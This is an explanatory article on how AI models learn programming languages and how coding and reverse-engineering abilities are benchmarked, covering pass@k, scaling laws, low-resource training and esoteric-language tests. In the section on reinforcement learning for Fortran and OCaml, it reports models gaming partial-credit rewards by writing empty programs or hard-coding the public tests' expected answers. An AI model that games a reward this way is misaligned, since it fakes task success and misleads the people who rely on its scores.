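# Can AI systems learn and exploit any programming language, and how is this tested?

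## What does it mean to learn or exploit a programming language?

A programming language is a notation for instructions that a computer can carry out. The Stack v2, a public collection of source code for training AI models, covers more than 600 of them, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). AI systems began to write usable programs around 2021. That year, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presented Codex, an OpenAI model that turned short English descriptions into Python functions. Today's models also read programs, including compiled ones whose makers never released the source code, and some models find security flaws in them.

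Popular tests of these abilities mostly use Python, JavaScript and a few other common languages. They don't show whether the skill carries over to a rare or newly invented language. The answer depends a good deal on how one defines "learn", "arbitrary" and "exploit".

### From source code to machine code

Here is a complete function in C, an old language that still underlies most operating systems:

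```c
int area(int width, int height) {
    return width * height;
}
```

This is source code, the form that people write and read. The syntax of C is the set of rules for what counts as a valid program. Without the semicolon, this text would no longer be C. The semantics are the rules for what a valid program does. Here the asterisk multiplies, and `return` passes the product back to the part of the program that called the function. If a programmer types a plus sign instead of the asterisk, the syntax is still valid and the program runs, but it gives the wrong area.

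A processor cannot run this text. A compiler translates it, ahead of time, into machine code, the numeric instructions that one family of processors accepts. For the processors in most desktop computers, a typical compiler reduces the function to three instructions. On the left they appear in assembly, a notation with one line of text per machine instruction, and on the right as the actual bytes:

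```
mov  eax, edi      89 f8
imul eax, esi      0f af c6
ret                c3
```

The top line copies the width into a register (a storage slot inside the processor), the middle one multiplies it by the height, and the last returns to the caller. A program in this form is called a binary. The words "width" and "height" are gone. The name "area" may survive in a table of symbols, unless the vendor removes that too. Anyone who has only the six bytes must work out from the rest of the program that the two numbers are the sides of a rectangle. This work is called reverse engineering, and part of it can be automated with decompilers, which produce source-like code from a binary. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (Radey, West and Fawaz, 2026) distinguishes static analysis, which examines a binary without running it, from dynamic analysis, which observes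 it as it runs.

Many languages instead use an interpreter, a program that reads source code and carries it out directly, without producing a machine code file. Bytecode is a middle ground between compiling to machine code and interpreting source code. It consists of compact instructions for a virtual machine, which is a processor that exists only as software. For example, a compiler that targets WebAssembly, a bytecode that web browsers run, translates the body of `area` into "fetch argument 0, fetch argument 1, multiply". Assembly and bytecode have their own syntax and semantics, so a claim about "any programming language" should cover them too.

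### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next token, a short chunk of text such as a word, part of a word or a run of spaces. Chen and colleagues found that a scheme designed for splitting English into tokens wasted tokens on the indentation in code. Adding tokens for runs of spaces let them represent the same code with about 30% fewer tokens. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, using examples. The prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it.

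An agent is a language model that acts in a loop with tools such as a shell, a file editor and an interpreter. It issues a command, receives the result and chooses its next step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the loop as the dividing line: a system without one is not an agent. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, budgets and instructions. (Some writers call all or part of it a scaffold.)

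Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent tests the model and harness together. Small changes to the harness can affect the score. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares an agent with and without a short instruction to stop and report difficulties. The instruction raised mean scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model and its effort setting. It made little difference on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

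### Three ways to learn a language

A model can learn a language during training, which stores the knowledge in its weights. In early OpenAI tests, a general GPT model with 12 billion parameters solved none of the 164 Python problems that Chen and colleagues had written, with one attempt per problem. A model of the same size with further training on 159 GB of Python from GitHub, the code-hosting site, solved 28.8%. This knowledge is available in every later session, but it depends on how much code people have published.

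A model can instead learn from a manual in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. The model's weights don't change, so it loses the information once the prompt is gone. It can also learn by running programs and observing the results, which requires an interpreter and several attempts.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) compared documentation, worked examples and interpreter feedback as ways for models to learn esoteric languages, which are working languages designed to be odd and used by few people. Every prompt contained the language's documentation. With that alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved two of 80 problems in Befunge-98, whose programs run in several directions across a grid. It solved seven when also given three worked examples, and nine when instead given up to five rounds of interpreter output. The best models solved all 80 in Python. In that experiment, neither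 documentation nor feedback came close to replacing training data, although an agent with its own shell can run far more than five rounds.

Manuals and experiments both add information to the prompt without changing the model's weights. A manual may be wrong or incomplete, while an interpreter shows what the language actually does, but only in the cases somebody tries. Developers also train models on the results of running the models' own code, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. In that case, the observations do affect the weights.

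### What counts as an arbitrary language

The weakest reading of "arbitrary" is any language in use. A model could meet that standard just by seeing enough of each language in training, so meeting it would tell us little about how the model handles novelty. The standard is harder to meet for low-resource languages, which have little public code. In Sharma and Chopra's GitHub counts, 684,596 repositories have the topic tag for Python and 11 have the tag for Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like the script of a play.

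On a more demanding reading, "any programming language" means any new language that comes with documentation. The AI system learned nothing about the language itself in training, though it may have learned a lot about similar ones. A new language that looks like Python with different keywords is much easier than one with an unfamiliar model of computation.

In the most demanding sense, "any programming language" includes languages without documentation, where the learner has only sample programs, an interpreter to experiment with, or a binary. Such languages occur in practice. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) lists miniature virtual machines among the textbook ways to protect a binary. The protection tool translates part of the program into bytecode for a machine that exists nowhere else, and an analyst has to work out the bytecode's rules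 before understanding the program.

The five languages in EsoLang-Bench are all Turing-complete, so each can express any algorithm that Python can, given enough time and memory. A failure there reflects the model or its tools, not the language's expressive power. A finite set of tests can refute the claim that a system can handle any language, but can't prove it. Radey and colleagues similarly note that no single procedure can reverse-engineer every machine-code binary, because the right tools and approach depend on how it was built.

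### Two senses of "exploit"

Exploiting a language can mean using it to write programs that do what the user wants, and perhaps making good use of the language's particular strengths. The word has a narrower meaning in computer security, where an exploit is a working use of a vulnerability, a flaw that someone can use to break a program's security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the flaw a zero-day vulnerability if the software's provider does not yet know about it.

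The `area` function illustrates the security sense. On most machines, a C `int` holds values up to 2,147,483,647. An image 50,000 pixels wide and 50,000 high has 2.5 billion pixels, which does not fit, and the C standard does not define the result. A program that used the function to allocate memory for the image could allocate the wrong amount, even though the code looks correct. The equivalent Python function would not have this flaw, because Python's integers grow as needed. The flaws a program can contain therefore depend partly on its language, which is one reason developers have been moving code from C to languages such as Rust that rule out whole classes of memory error.

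Skill at programming in a language does not guarantee skill at exploiting programs written in it, or vice versa. A fluent C programmer may never have found a vulnerability, and an attacker may not need to write any C, since the input that triggers a flaw is often a malformed file or message. Attackers also don't always have source code to read. Spence and colleagues cite a US government catalogue in which 46.5% of the vulnerabilities known to have been exploited come from vendors that do not release their source. They also left exploit writing out of their reverse-engineering test, arguing that a combined score would blur two different abilities.

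### How tests grade code

Chen and colleagues argued against grading a program by comparing its text with a model answer, because a problem has many correct solutions that look different. In the `area` example, `height * width` is just as good as the original, while `width + height` differs from the original by one character and is wrong. They tested BLEU, a measure of textual overlap from machine translation, and found that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones.

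The alternative, now standard, is execution-based grading, which runs the program on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. HumanEval, the test set of Chen and colleagues, has an average of 7.7 such checks per problem. One check is rarely enough. For example, a test of `area` with width 2 and height 2 would pass the version that adds, since 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 both equal 4. Test designers usually also hide the checks from the model, because a program could otherwise just print the expected answers.

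Scoring is often all-or-nothing. In EsoLang-Bench, each problem has six tests, and a program solves the problem only if its output matches byte for byte on all six. This score is strict and unambiguous, but it doesn't distinguish a program that passes five tests from one that doesn't run. SWE-bench Verified, which draws its tasks from real bug reports in Python projects, requires a fix to make the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed. Other designs give partial credit. Spence and colleagues, for example, set six separately graded tasks for each binary. Still others compare models with people. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

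Models also vary from one attempt to the next, so a score has to specify the number of tries. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen and colleagues estimate it by making n attempts at a problem, where n is at least k, and counting the c that succeed:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible draws of k attempts in which every attempt fails. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one success. The benchmark score is the average of this result over all problems.

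Suppose a model makes four attempts and one succeeds, so that n = 4 and c = 1. For k = 1 the fraction is C(3, 1) / C(4, 1) = 3/4, so pass@1 is 25%. For k = 2 it is 3/6, so pass@2 is 50%. For k = 4 it is zero, because there are only three failures to choose from, so pass@4 is 100%. Chen and colleagues show that putting the measured 25% into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead, which would give about 68% for four attempts, produces a biased estimate.

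The same four attempts thus yield a score of 25% or 100%, and which score is relevant depends on whether anybody can tell the good attempt from the bad ones. Chen and colleagues drew 100 attempts per problem from an improved Codex. Choosing among them with the unit tests solved 77.5% of the problems, while choosing the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token solved 44.5%. An attacker can often check an exploit by trying it, but there may be no such check for an account of what an unknown binary does. Spence and colleagues report this problem with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reached 99.2% at pass@4 with no budget cap and its cyber safeguards off, but picking out the correct candidate remained difficult. Where every run has to work, Anthropic's guide recommends the opposite measure, the chance that all k attempts succeed. An agent that is right 75% of the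 time succeeds on three out of three attempts only about 42% of the time.

All of these scores assume that the model has not seen the answers before. Contamination is the presence of test material, or of material that gives it away, in a model's training data. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand to avoid this, having found more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces. Spence and colleagues argue that much less specific leaks can compromise reverse-engineering tests, because a model that recognises a program already knows what it is for. Their team spent over 5,000 hours of expert time writing 19 private programs from scratch. Sharma and Chopra rely on there being little code in their five languages and no commercial reason for developers to train on more. They have published their test cases, though, so that protection may weaken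 for models trained later.

Training on a lot of Python does not contaminate a test of Python, since that is how the model learned the language. What counts as contamination depends on what "arbitrary" means. If the claim is about any language in use, the model can fairly learn from a manual in its training data, but that manual would invalidate a test of whether it can learn languages that nobody has documented.

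## How do models learn programming languages from training data?

Most of what a model knows about a programming language comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. The developer feeds it a huge collection of text and code. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. The model learns the language's rules without being given a grammar, because following the rules improves its predictions.

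In the `area` function, the most likely token after `int area(int width, int height) { return width *` is `height`. A closing bracket would break the syntax of C, and a second `width` would be valid but odd, because it would leave `height` unused. The asterisk was fairly predictable too, because functions named "area" usually multiply. Models learn libraries in the same way. A Python file that imports a plotting library will probably call that library's functions later, in one of a few common orders. A model trained on thousands of such files can predict the calls and their arguments, but one trained on only a handful may produce a plausible name for a function that doesn't exist.

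Researchers score these predictions with the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss is better. A loss of 0.7 means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 50% on average (using the geometric mean, e^−0.7 ≈ 0.50). Researchers usually report the validation loss, which they compute on files kept out of training.

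Loss is generally lower on code than on ordinary prose, according to *Scaling Laws for Code: A More Data-Hungry Regime* (2025), probably because code has strict syntax, stock templates and common idioms. But reducing the loss further took considerably more extra data for code than for prose, and the models in the study showed no sign of levelling off.

Most programming languages have little training data. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) report in *Agnostics* that 10 of the 619 languages in The Stack v2, a dataset of source code, make up over 90% of the data. The dataset has about 200 GB of Python but about 2 GB of Julia and Fortran, which scientists use for numerical work.

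### How loss falls with size and data

The most detailed measurements of single languages come from Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, a separate paper with the same main title. They trained 420 models from scratch, each on one language only. The experiment covered seven languages, ten model sizes from 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters and six amounts of training data from 2 to 64 billion tokens. For each language they then fitted a formula to the validation losses:

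L(N, D) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (D_c / D)^α_D + L_∞

L is the validation loss, N the number of parameters in the model and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. The constants N_c and D_c set the scale of these terms. For example, the first term is 1 when N equals N_c. The exponents α_N and α_D determine how quickly each term shrinks as N and D grow. L_∞ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can fully predict what a programmer will write next.

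The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* lists the fitted values, shown here from the lowest irreducible loss to the highest:

| Language | L_∞ | α_D (data) | α_N (model size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C# | 0.288 | 1.350 | 0.321 |
| Rust | 0.397 | 1.297 | 0.643 |
| Java | 0.397 | 1.129 | 0.447 |
| Go | 0.414 | 1.149 | 0.845 |
| TypeScript | 0.518 | 1.303 | 0.439 |
| JavaScript | 0.554 | 1.247 | 0.692 |
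| Python | 0.566 | 1.217 | 0.221 |

Doubling the data multiplies the second term by 2^−α_D. For Python this factor is 0.43, so doubling the data removes 57% of the loss due to scarce data, while doubling the parameters removes only 14% of the loss due to model size. In Go, doubling the parameters removes 44%. The data exponent is larger than the parameter exponent in all seven languages, which fits Yang and colleagues' conclusion that extra data helped more than extra parameters.

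The table supports the finding that languages differ in both their exponents and their irreducible loss, but some of the other conclusions in the paper and the survey are less well supported. Both claim that interpreted languages have larger exponents than compiled ones, and that Python has the highest α_N and α_D. In the table, Python has the lowest α_N of the seven languages and only the fifth-highest α_D.

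The L_∞ values are also rough. In a later experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a model on JavaScript alone and got a loss of 0.542, slightly below the supposed floor of 0.554. Unless the two experiments used different validation files, 0.554 can't be the true floor.

A low loss also doesn't mean that a model programs well in a language. Java and C# require many set phrases that are easy to predict, which lowers their average loss. One of Yang and colleagues' larger models, with 7 billion parameters, solved 34% of the Python problems in MultiPL-E, an older benchmark that translates HumanEval into other languages. It solved only 15% of the Java problems, although Java has a lower irreducible loss than Python.

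### What one language teaches about another

If data is scarce in one language, a developer can add code in another. Yang and colleagues tested this with a fixed budget of 128 billion tokens. In the baseline, they trained a model on 64 billion tokens of the target language twice over. In the alternative, they replaced the second pass with 64 billion tokens of a different language. They measured the loss on the target language alone. The gain from mixing is then:

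gain = loss with repetition − loss with mixing

A positive gain means that the other language helped. With Java as the target, repetition gave a loss of 0.9034, while Java plus C# gave 0.7175. The gain is 0.1859, or 20.6% of the baseline. In terms of probabilities, the model's average for the correct token rose from about 41% to about 49%. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts in the opposite order, and its table has some losses under the wrong languages. Its discussion and percentages agree with the definition here.)

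Java gained from every language it was paired with, by 6% with Python and by 11% to 13% with the other four. JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Go and Rust gained less, between about 1% and 5.5%. Python gained 0.010 from Java but lost between 0.007 and 0.021 with each of the others, even though adding Python helped all six other languages.

The Java figure is therefore the highest in the range and shouldn't be treated as typical. It may also be partly due to an unusual baseline. Java's baseline loss of 0.903 is more than twice its irreducible loss, whereas the other languages' baseline losses were fairly close to their irreducible losses.

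The comparison also combines two effects, because the mixed model's 64 billion extra tokens were both new and in a second language, while the baseline repeated old ones. A third model trained on 128 billion tokens of unrepeated Java would have separated these effects. But when a language has no more code available, repetition is the realistic alternative to adding a second language, so the experiment still compares the practical options.

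Yang and colleagues also tried training models on explicit translations. They built a training set of 1 trillion tokens, 900 billion of them code, in which Python programs had equivalents in the six other languages. One set of models trained on the files in shuffled order. Another trained on documents that each contained a program followed by its translation. Every pair included Python, so no document paired Java with Go, for example.

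To test the models, engineers chose 50 Python files from GitHub and annotators wrote equivalents in the other languages by hand. This gave 2,100 translation tasks in 42 directions, 12 of them to or from Python and 30 between other languages. Training on pairs lowered the loss in the 12 directions included in the training pairs and in the 30 that were not. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model uses Python as a bridge, in effect going from Java to Python to Go. That is plausible, but they did not examine the models' internal workings to check. The loss measures only how well a model predicts one reference translation, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the model's own translation would run.

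Results were more mixed on tests that run the code. At 7 billion parameters, paired translations raised the share of MultiPL-E problems solved in Java, the weakest language, from 14.6% to 32.3%. The share fell in two stronger languages, from 34.2% to 26.2% in Python and from 37.3% to 32.9% in C#, and changed little or not at all in JavaScript and TypeScript. The average over the five languages rose by 1.3 points, but without Java it would have fallen by almost 3 points.

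All seven languages in these experiments are widely used. Yang and colleagues write that adding other languages to the training data can significantly improve performance on low-resource ones, but they tested no low-resource languages and list these and specialised languages as unexplored. Even their low-data condition had 64 billion tokens of the target language, far more than exists for Fortran.

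### Shared features inside the model

Transfer between languages would make sense if a model stored some of its knowledge in a form that several languages share. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for such a form in two models from Meta's Llama family as the models translated code. They used the logit lens, which converts the model's state at an intermediate layer into a token, as if that layer were the last. In one example, CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, which writes a range of numbers with two dots. The intermediate layers yielded words such as "range", "until" and "interval". These are not keywords in Java or Rust, but in English or other programming languages they mean much the same as the two dots.

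Kargaran and colleagues also measured how often a code snippet's internal representation was closest to that of the same snippet in another language. C# matched the other languages best overall, while Python had fewer matches. This fits the mixing experiment, where Java gained most from C# and Python gained almost nothing. The models and methods differed, so the agreement is only suggestive.

Studies of individual neurons, the units in a network whose activity varies with the input, support the same conclusion. Kargaran and colleagues selected about 400 neurons per language that were active mainly for that language, and switched them off. They had trouble finding neurons for Java or C# whose removal hurt performance in that language alone. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) likewise found some neurons specific to one language and a universal set that matters for code in general.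 It also found that shared concepts were concentrated in the middle layers.

In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared the neurons that respond to Python and Rust constructs in two models of about 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. For each construct, such as a loop, he ran 50 varied prompts that contained it and kept the neurons that were active in all of them. He then removed those that also responded to the keyword alone, for example inside a comment. He paired seven constructs that do the same job in both languages and counted a pair as shared if more than 10% of the neurons overlapped. All seven pairs were shared in DeepSeek-Coder and six in Qwen2.5-Coder. The exception was function definition, which Python writes with `def` and indentation and Rust with `fn` and braces. Overlap ranged from 53% for loops in DeepSeek-Coder to 4% for function definitions in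 Qwen2.5-Coder.

An overlap doesn't prove that the model relies on the shared neurons. To test whether it does, Wilam switched them off for seven Python constructs in Qwen2.5-Coder. For four constructs, the model's predictions got clearly worse than when he switched off the same number of random neurons. The results for two others were marginal, and `break` failed the test. He did not repeat the test for Rust or for the other model.

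If these findings hold more widely, a model learning a new language can reuse much of what it already knows if the language has ordinary loops and functions, and less if it doesn't. Wilam's two languages are both imperative, meaning that programs consist of step-by-step commands, and he leaves open whether the results extend to other kinds of language.

### Training on a language with little public code

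Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues report that earlier attempts to improve models in low-resource languages by training them more on existing code achieved little. Showing the model rare languages more often during pretraining brought only small improvements. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialised dataset, had a negligible effect when the data was code the model had already seen in pretraining.

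Another approach is to create training data by translating existing code. MultiPL-T, a 2024 method, starts with Python functions and their unit tests. A model writes up to 50 or 100 candidate translations of each function into the rare language, a small purpose-built compiler translates the tests, and only candidates that pass go into the fine-tuning data. About 30% of the functions yielded a working translation. However, someone has to write the test compiler for every new language, and some Python data types have no natural counterpart.

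Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues avoid this by judging programs only by their input and output. They use a language model to rewrite each problem so that the program reads and prints text. For example, a Python task with a function `is_not_prime(n)` becomes a program that reads a number and prints "True" or "False". The same tests then work in every language. To add a language, a person writes a short configuration file that explains how to install, compile and run it. This took about an hour each for OCaml and Fortran.

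The training itself is reinforcement learning on contest problems from Codeforces. The model makes 32 attempts at a problem, and each gets a reward R of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. The algorithm, called GRPO, converts the rewards into advantages:

advantage = (R − mean of the 32 rewards) / standard deviation of the 32 rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt out of 32 succeeds, the mean reward is about 0.03 and the standard deviation about 0.18. The successful attempt then has an advantage of about 5.5 and each failure about −0.18, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 32 fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

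The method can thus start from very little skill, but it needs some. Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, improved at Fortran even though it initially passed the tests in only 0.09% of its attempts. To get even this initial success in OCaml and Fortran, the team showed faulty programs to o3, a stronger OpenAI model, and put o3's advice about the language into the prompt during training. They removed the advice for the final test, so the improvement had to come from changes to the model's weights.

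They also tried giving partial credit, for instance to programs that ran without errors but printed the wrong output. The models tended to learn to get the reward without solving the problem, by writing empty programs or copying the public tests' expected answers into the code.

The final test used 499 contest problems from the LiveCodeBench collection. Each trained score belongs to a separate model that specialised in that language. The figures are pass@1 in percent, without extended reasoning:

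| Model | Lua | Julia | R | OCaml | Fortran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B, original | 11 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 3 4B, trained | 23 | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 |
| Qwen 3 8B, original | 11 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3 8B, trained | 25 | 25 | 19 | 7 | 17 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 22 | 26 | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25 | 22 | 13 | 7 | 3 |

The small models caught up with models about four to eighteen times their size that had not had this training. In Fortran they also beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 6% without extended reasoning and 12% with it. Imitating Sonnet 4 worked less well than reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on 1,987 of its Fortran solutions, Qwen 3 4B scored 3% at best. Two models smaller than Qwen 3 4B did not improve with reinforcement learning, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them.

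Since the models practised on contest problems, they may have become better at contests rather than at the language. The gains on MultiPL-E, which asks for short functions, were indeed smaller: Qwen 3 4B went from 61% to 64% in Lua and from 36% to 43% in R. An analysis of 500 OCaml programs per model suggests that the language did improve, though. The share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions from 60% to 32%. Logic errors rose from 18% to 25%, possibly because they had been hidden behind more basic mistakes. (Sonnet 4 assigned these labels, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

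The phrase "any programming language" in the paper's full title is accurate for the tooling, which needs only a way to run programs from the command line, but not for the learning, because a model that never succeeds in a language gets no reward. The esoteric languages that Sharma and Chopra tested are closer to that situation than Fortran is.

### Scores across languages today

Newer models with tools have narrowed the gap in accuracy between languages, at least on contest problems. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 LiveCodeBench problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. The models worked as agents with a compiler, could see all the tests, and had up to 40 turns and 10 minutes per problem. Accuracy depended little on the language, except that Google's Gemma 4 did much worse in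 OCaml.

Wu and colleagues compared the number of tokens each model produced for the same problem in different languages. OCaml took between 1.28 and 1.69 times as many as Python, depending on the model. The results for Java and Rust varied more, and with Gemma neither differed significantly from Python. Qwen 3.6 typically had a working Python program after one turn but needed six turns in OCaml. The agents repeatedly wrote OCaml that did not compile, and sometimes wrote a prototype in Python first.

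Despite these results, the models may still know OCaml less well than Python, because an agent that can run the compiler and the tests can find and fix mistakes caused by gaps in its knowledge. The extra tokens roughly reflect how much of this correction it needed. In the earlier experiment, Sonnet 4 had one attempt, no compiler and no extended reasoning, and solved 6% of the OCaml problems. The models in the later results are also newer than Sonnet 4, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from the tools.

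Contest programs are short and use few libraries. Benchmarks built from real software projects are more demanding, and several now go beyond Python. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) describes two. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby and Rust, and SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) notes that such benchmarks take a lot of work to build. Multi-SWE-bench, for example, relied on expert annotation and manual checking for its seven languages.

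The number of tasks per language can therefore be small. *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026) counts 43 Rust tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual and 239 in Multi-SWE-bench, compared with 500 Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With 43 tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points, so a modest gap between Rust and another language could easily be due to chance.

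A larger benchmark, *Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026), does show a systematic gap between languages. It contains 1,963 tasks in Python, Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. In each task, an agent reads a bug report and has to write a test that fails on the faulty code and passes on the fixed code. Kusama and colleagues tested four agent systems, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Part of the gap came from how projects in each language organise their tests, which an agent has to know or work out in addition to the language itself. Other failures, such as missing a setup step that the bug report didn't mention, occurred across languages. None of these project-based benchmarks includes Fortran, Julia or OCaml, so the evidence for those languages still comes mainly from short, self-contained problems.

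## Can a model program in a language it has hardly seen?

Fortran and OCaml are rare only compared with languages like Python. Both have textbooks, decades of public code, and ordinary loops and functions. The five esoteric languages in Sharma and Chopra's EsoLang-Bench are much less familiar. Two of them are the grid-based Befunge-98 and the play-like Shakespeare. The third is Brainfuck, whose programs use eight one-character commands to move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks are instructions. Unlambda has no variables and builds everything, even numbers, out of functions.

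The benchmark uses the same 80 problems for every language, with 20 at each of four difficulty levels. An easy problem might ask for the sum of two integers, and a medium one for a factorial. The hard level includes counting the primes up to a given number, and the extra-hard level includes finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. Today's models can solve nearly all of these problems in a familiar language. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 in both Python and JavaScript. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B solved 79 in each.

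### Writing from a manual

Sharma and Chopra tested these four models and OpenAI's o4-mini with five prompting methods. Two gave the model a single attempt, one with three solved examples and one without. The other three let it revise its program up to five times. Of these, one gave the model the raw interpreter output, one added comments from a second model, and one began with a plan in pseudocode.

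GPT-5.4 solved nine Befunge-98 problems (11.2%) when given raw interpreter output, and no model did better in any esoteric language. Adding comments from a second model brought no further improvement. Every problem solved in an esoteric language came from the easiest level, and repeated attempts made little difference. With only documentation and eight attempts per problem, GPT-5.4 solved seven Befunge-98 problems at least once.

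The table gives the best score in each language across all models and methods, with Sharma and Chopra's counts of GitHub repositories and the main reason that GPT-5.4's programs failed:

| Language | Repositories | Best score (of 80) | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 5 | wrong logic |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | invalid syntax |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 9 | wrong logic |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1 | invalid syntax |
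| Shakespeare | 11 | 2 | invalid syntax |

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 mostly wrote valid programs. Only 15% to 20% of its attempts had invalid syntax, while 35% to 60% ran to the end but printed the wrong output. Typically the model had a sensible algorithm but made a mistake translating it, such as stopping one memory cell too early in Brainfuck or turning the wrong way at a branch in Befunge-98. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of attempts failed before the program could run. In Shakespeare, for example, the model had characters speak before they had come on stage.

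Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference to the amount of training data, and describe Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare as the three rarest languages. Their counts don't quite support this, since Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Whitespace but the best score. The form of the language probably matters too. Almost any arrangement of Brainfuck's commands is valid as long as the brackets match, so a model can hardly get the syntax wrong, whereas Shakespeare has many syntax rules.

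The zero for Whitespace should be treated with caution. The models kept adding visible text, such as an English introduction, and the benchmark's interpreter rejected it. Standard Whitespace ignores visible characters, although the spaces between English words would still count as instructions and probably break the program. It is also odd that the three solved examples didn't help. Sharma and Chopra write that the examples did not reveal answers to test problems, but their list for Whitespace includes "Print Hello World" and "Sum Two Integers", which are both among the 80 test problems. If the models were shown those solutions, they could have scored by copying them. Sharma and Chopra checked that the models' tokenisers distinguish spaces, tabs and line breaks, but some other fault in how the test handled invisible characters could still have contributed to the zero.

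### When examples help

Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points from three solved examples, but their table of results implies a gain of only 0.25 points. Across the five models and five languages, the number of solved problems rose from 26 to 31 out of 2,000, though several scores fell.

Examples helped more in an earlier study of four other languages, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang, Amjith and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had a model write solutions, checked these by hand, and put the correct ones into later prompts as examples. With solutions from a DeepSeek model, accuracy in Pyth rose from 16.7% to 30.8%. In Minipy, accuracy on HumanEval problems rose from 51% to 65%.

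Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference to the languages. They say Pyth is derived from Python, so an example shows the model how to re-express something it already knows, while nothing in Python corresponds to a Befunge-98 grid. Pyth resembles Python more in meaning than in appearance; for example, it writes 3 × 4 as `*3 4`. Their explanation fits the evidence from training, where languages with similar constructs shared more of a model's internal features. But the studies also used different examples. Wang and colleagues report that a few examples of analogous problems can give large gains, while Sharma and Chopra used the same three easy programs for every problem in a language. Neither study tried both kinds of example in the same language.

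### The same problems with an agent's tools

The scores changed dramatically when the models could work as agents. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six agents the same 80 problems in four of the languages. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. The figures are problems solved out of 80, with the mean in percent:

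| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.3 |

"Xhigh" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, and Sharma and Chopra had also used it. No model had solved anything in Whitespace before, but it was now the easiest language.

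The scores are fairly stable. In two repeat sessions for each agent and language, the score never differed from the first session's by more than two problems. On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also solved only one or two fewer problems per language in a different harness.

It would be wrong to credit the improvement to any single cause, because the two studies differed in many ways:

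| | EsoLang-Bench | Agent study |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | none; the model only wrote text | shell, file editor, other programming languages |
| Files | nothing carried over between problems | one workspace for all 80 problems |
| Interpreter runs | none, or one after each version | unlimited, on inputs of the agent's choice |
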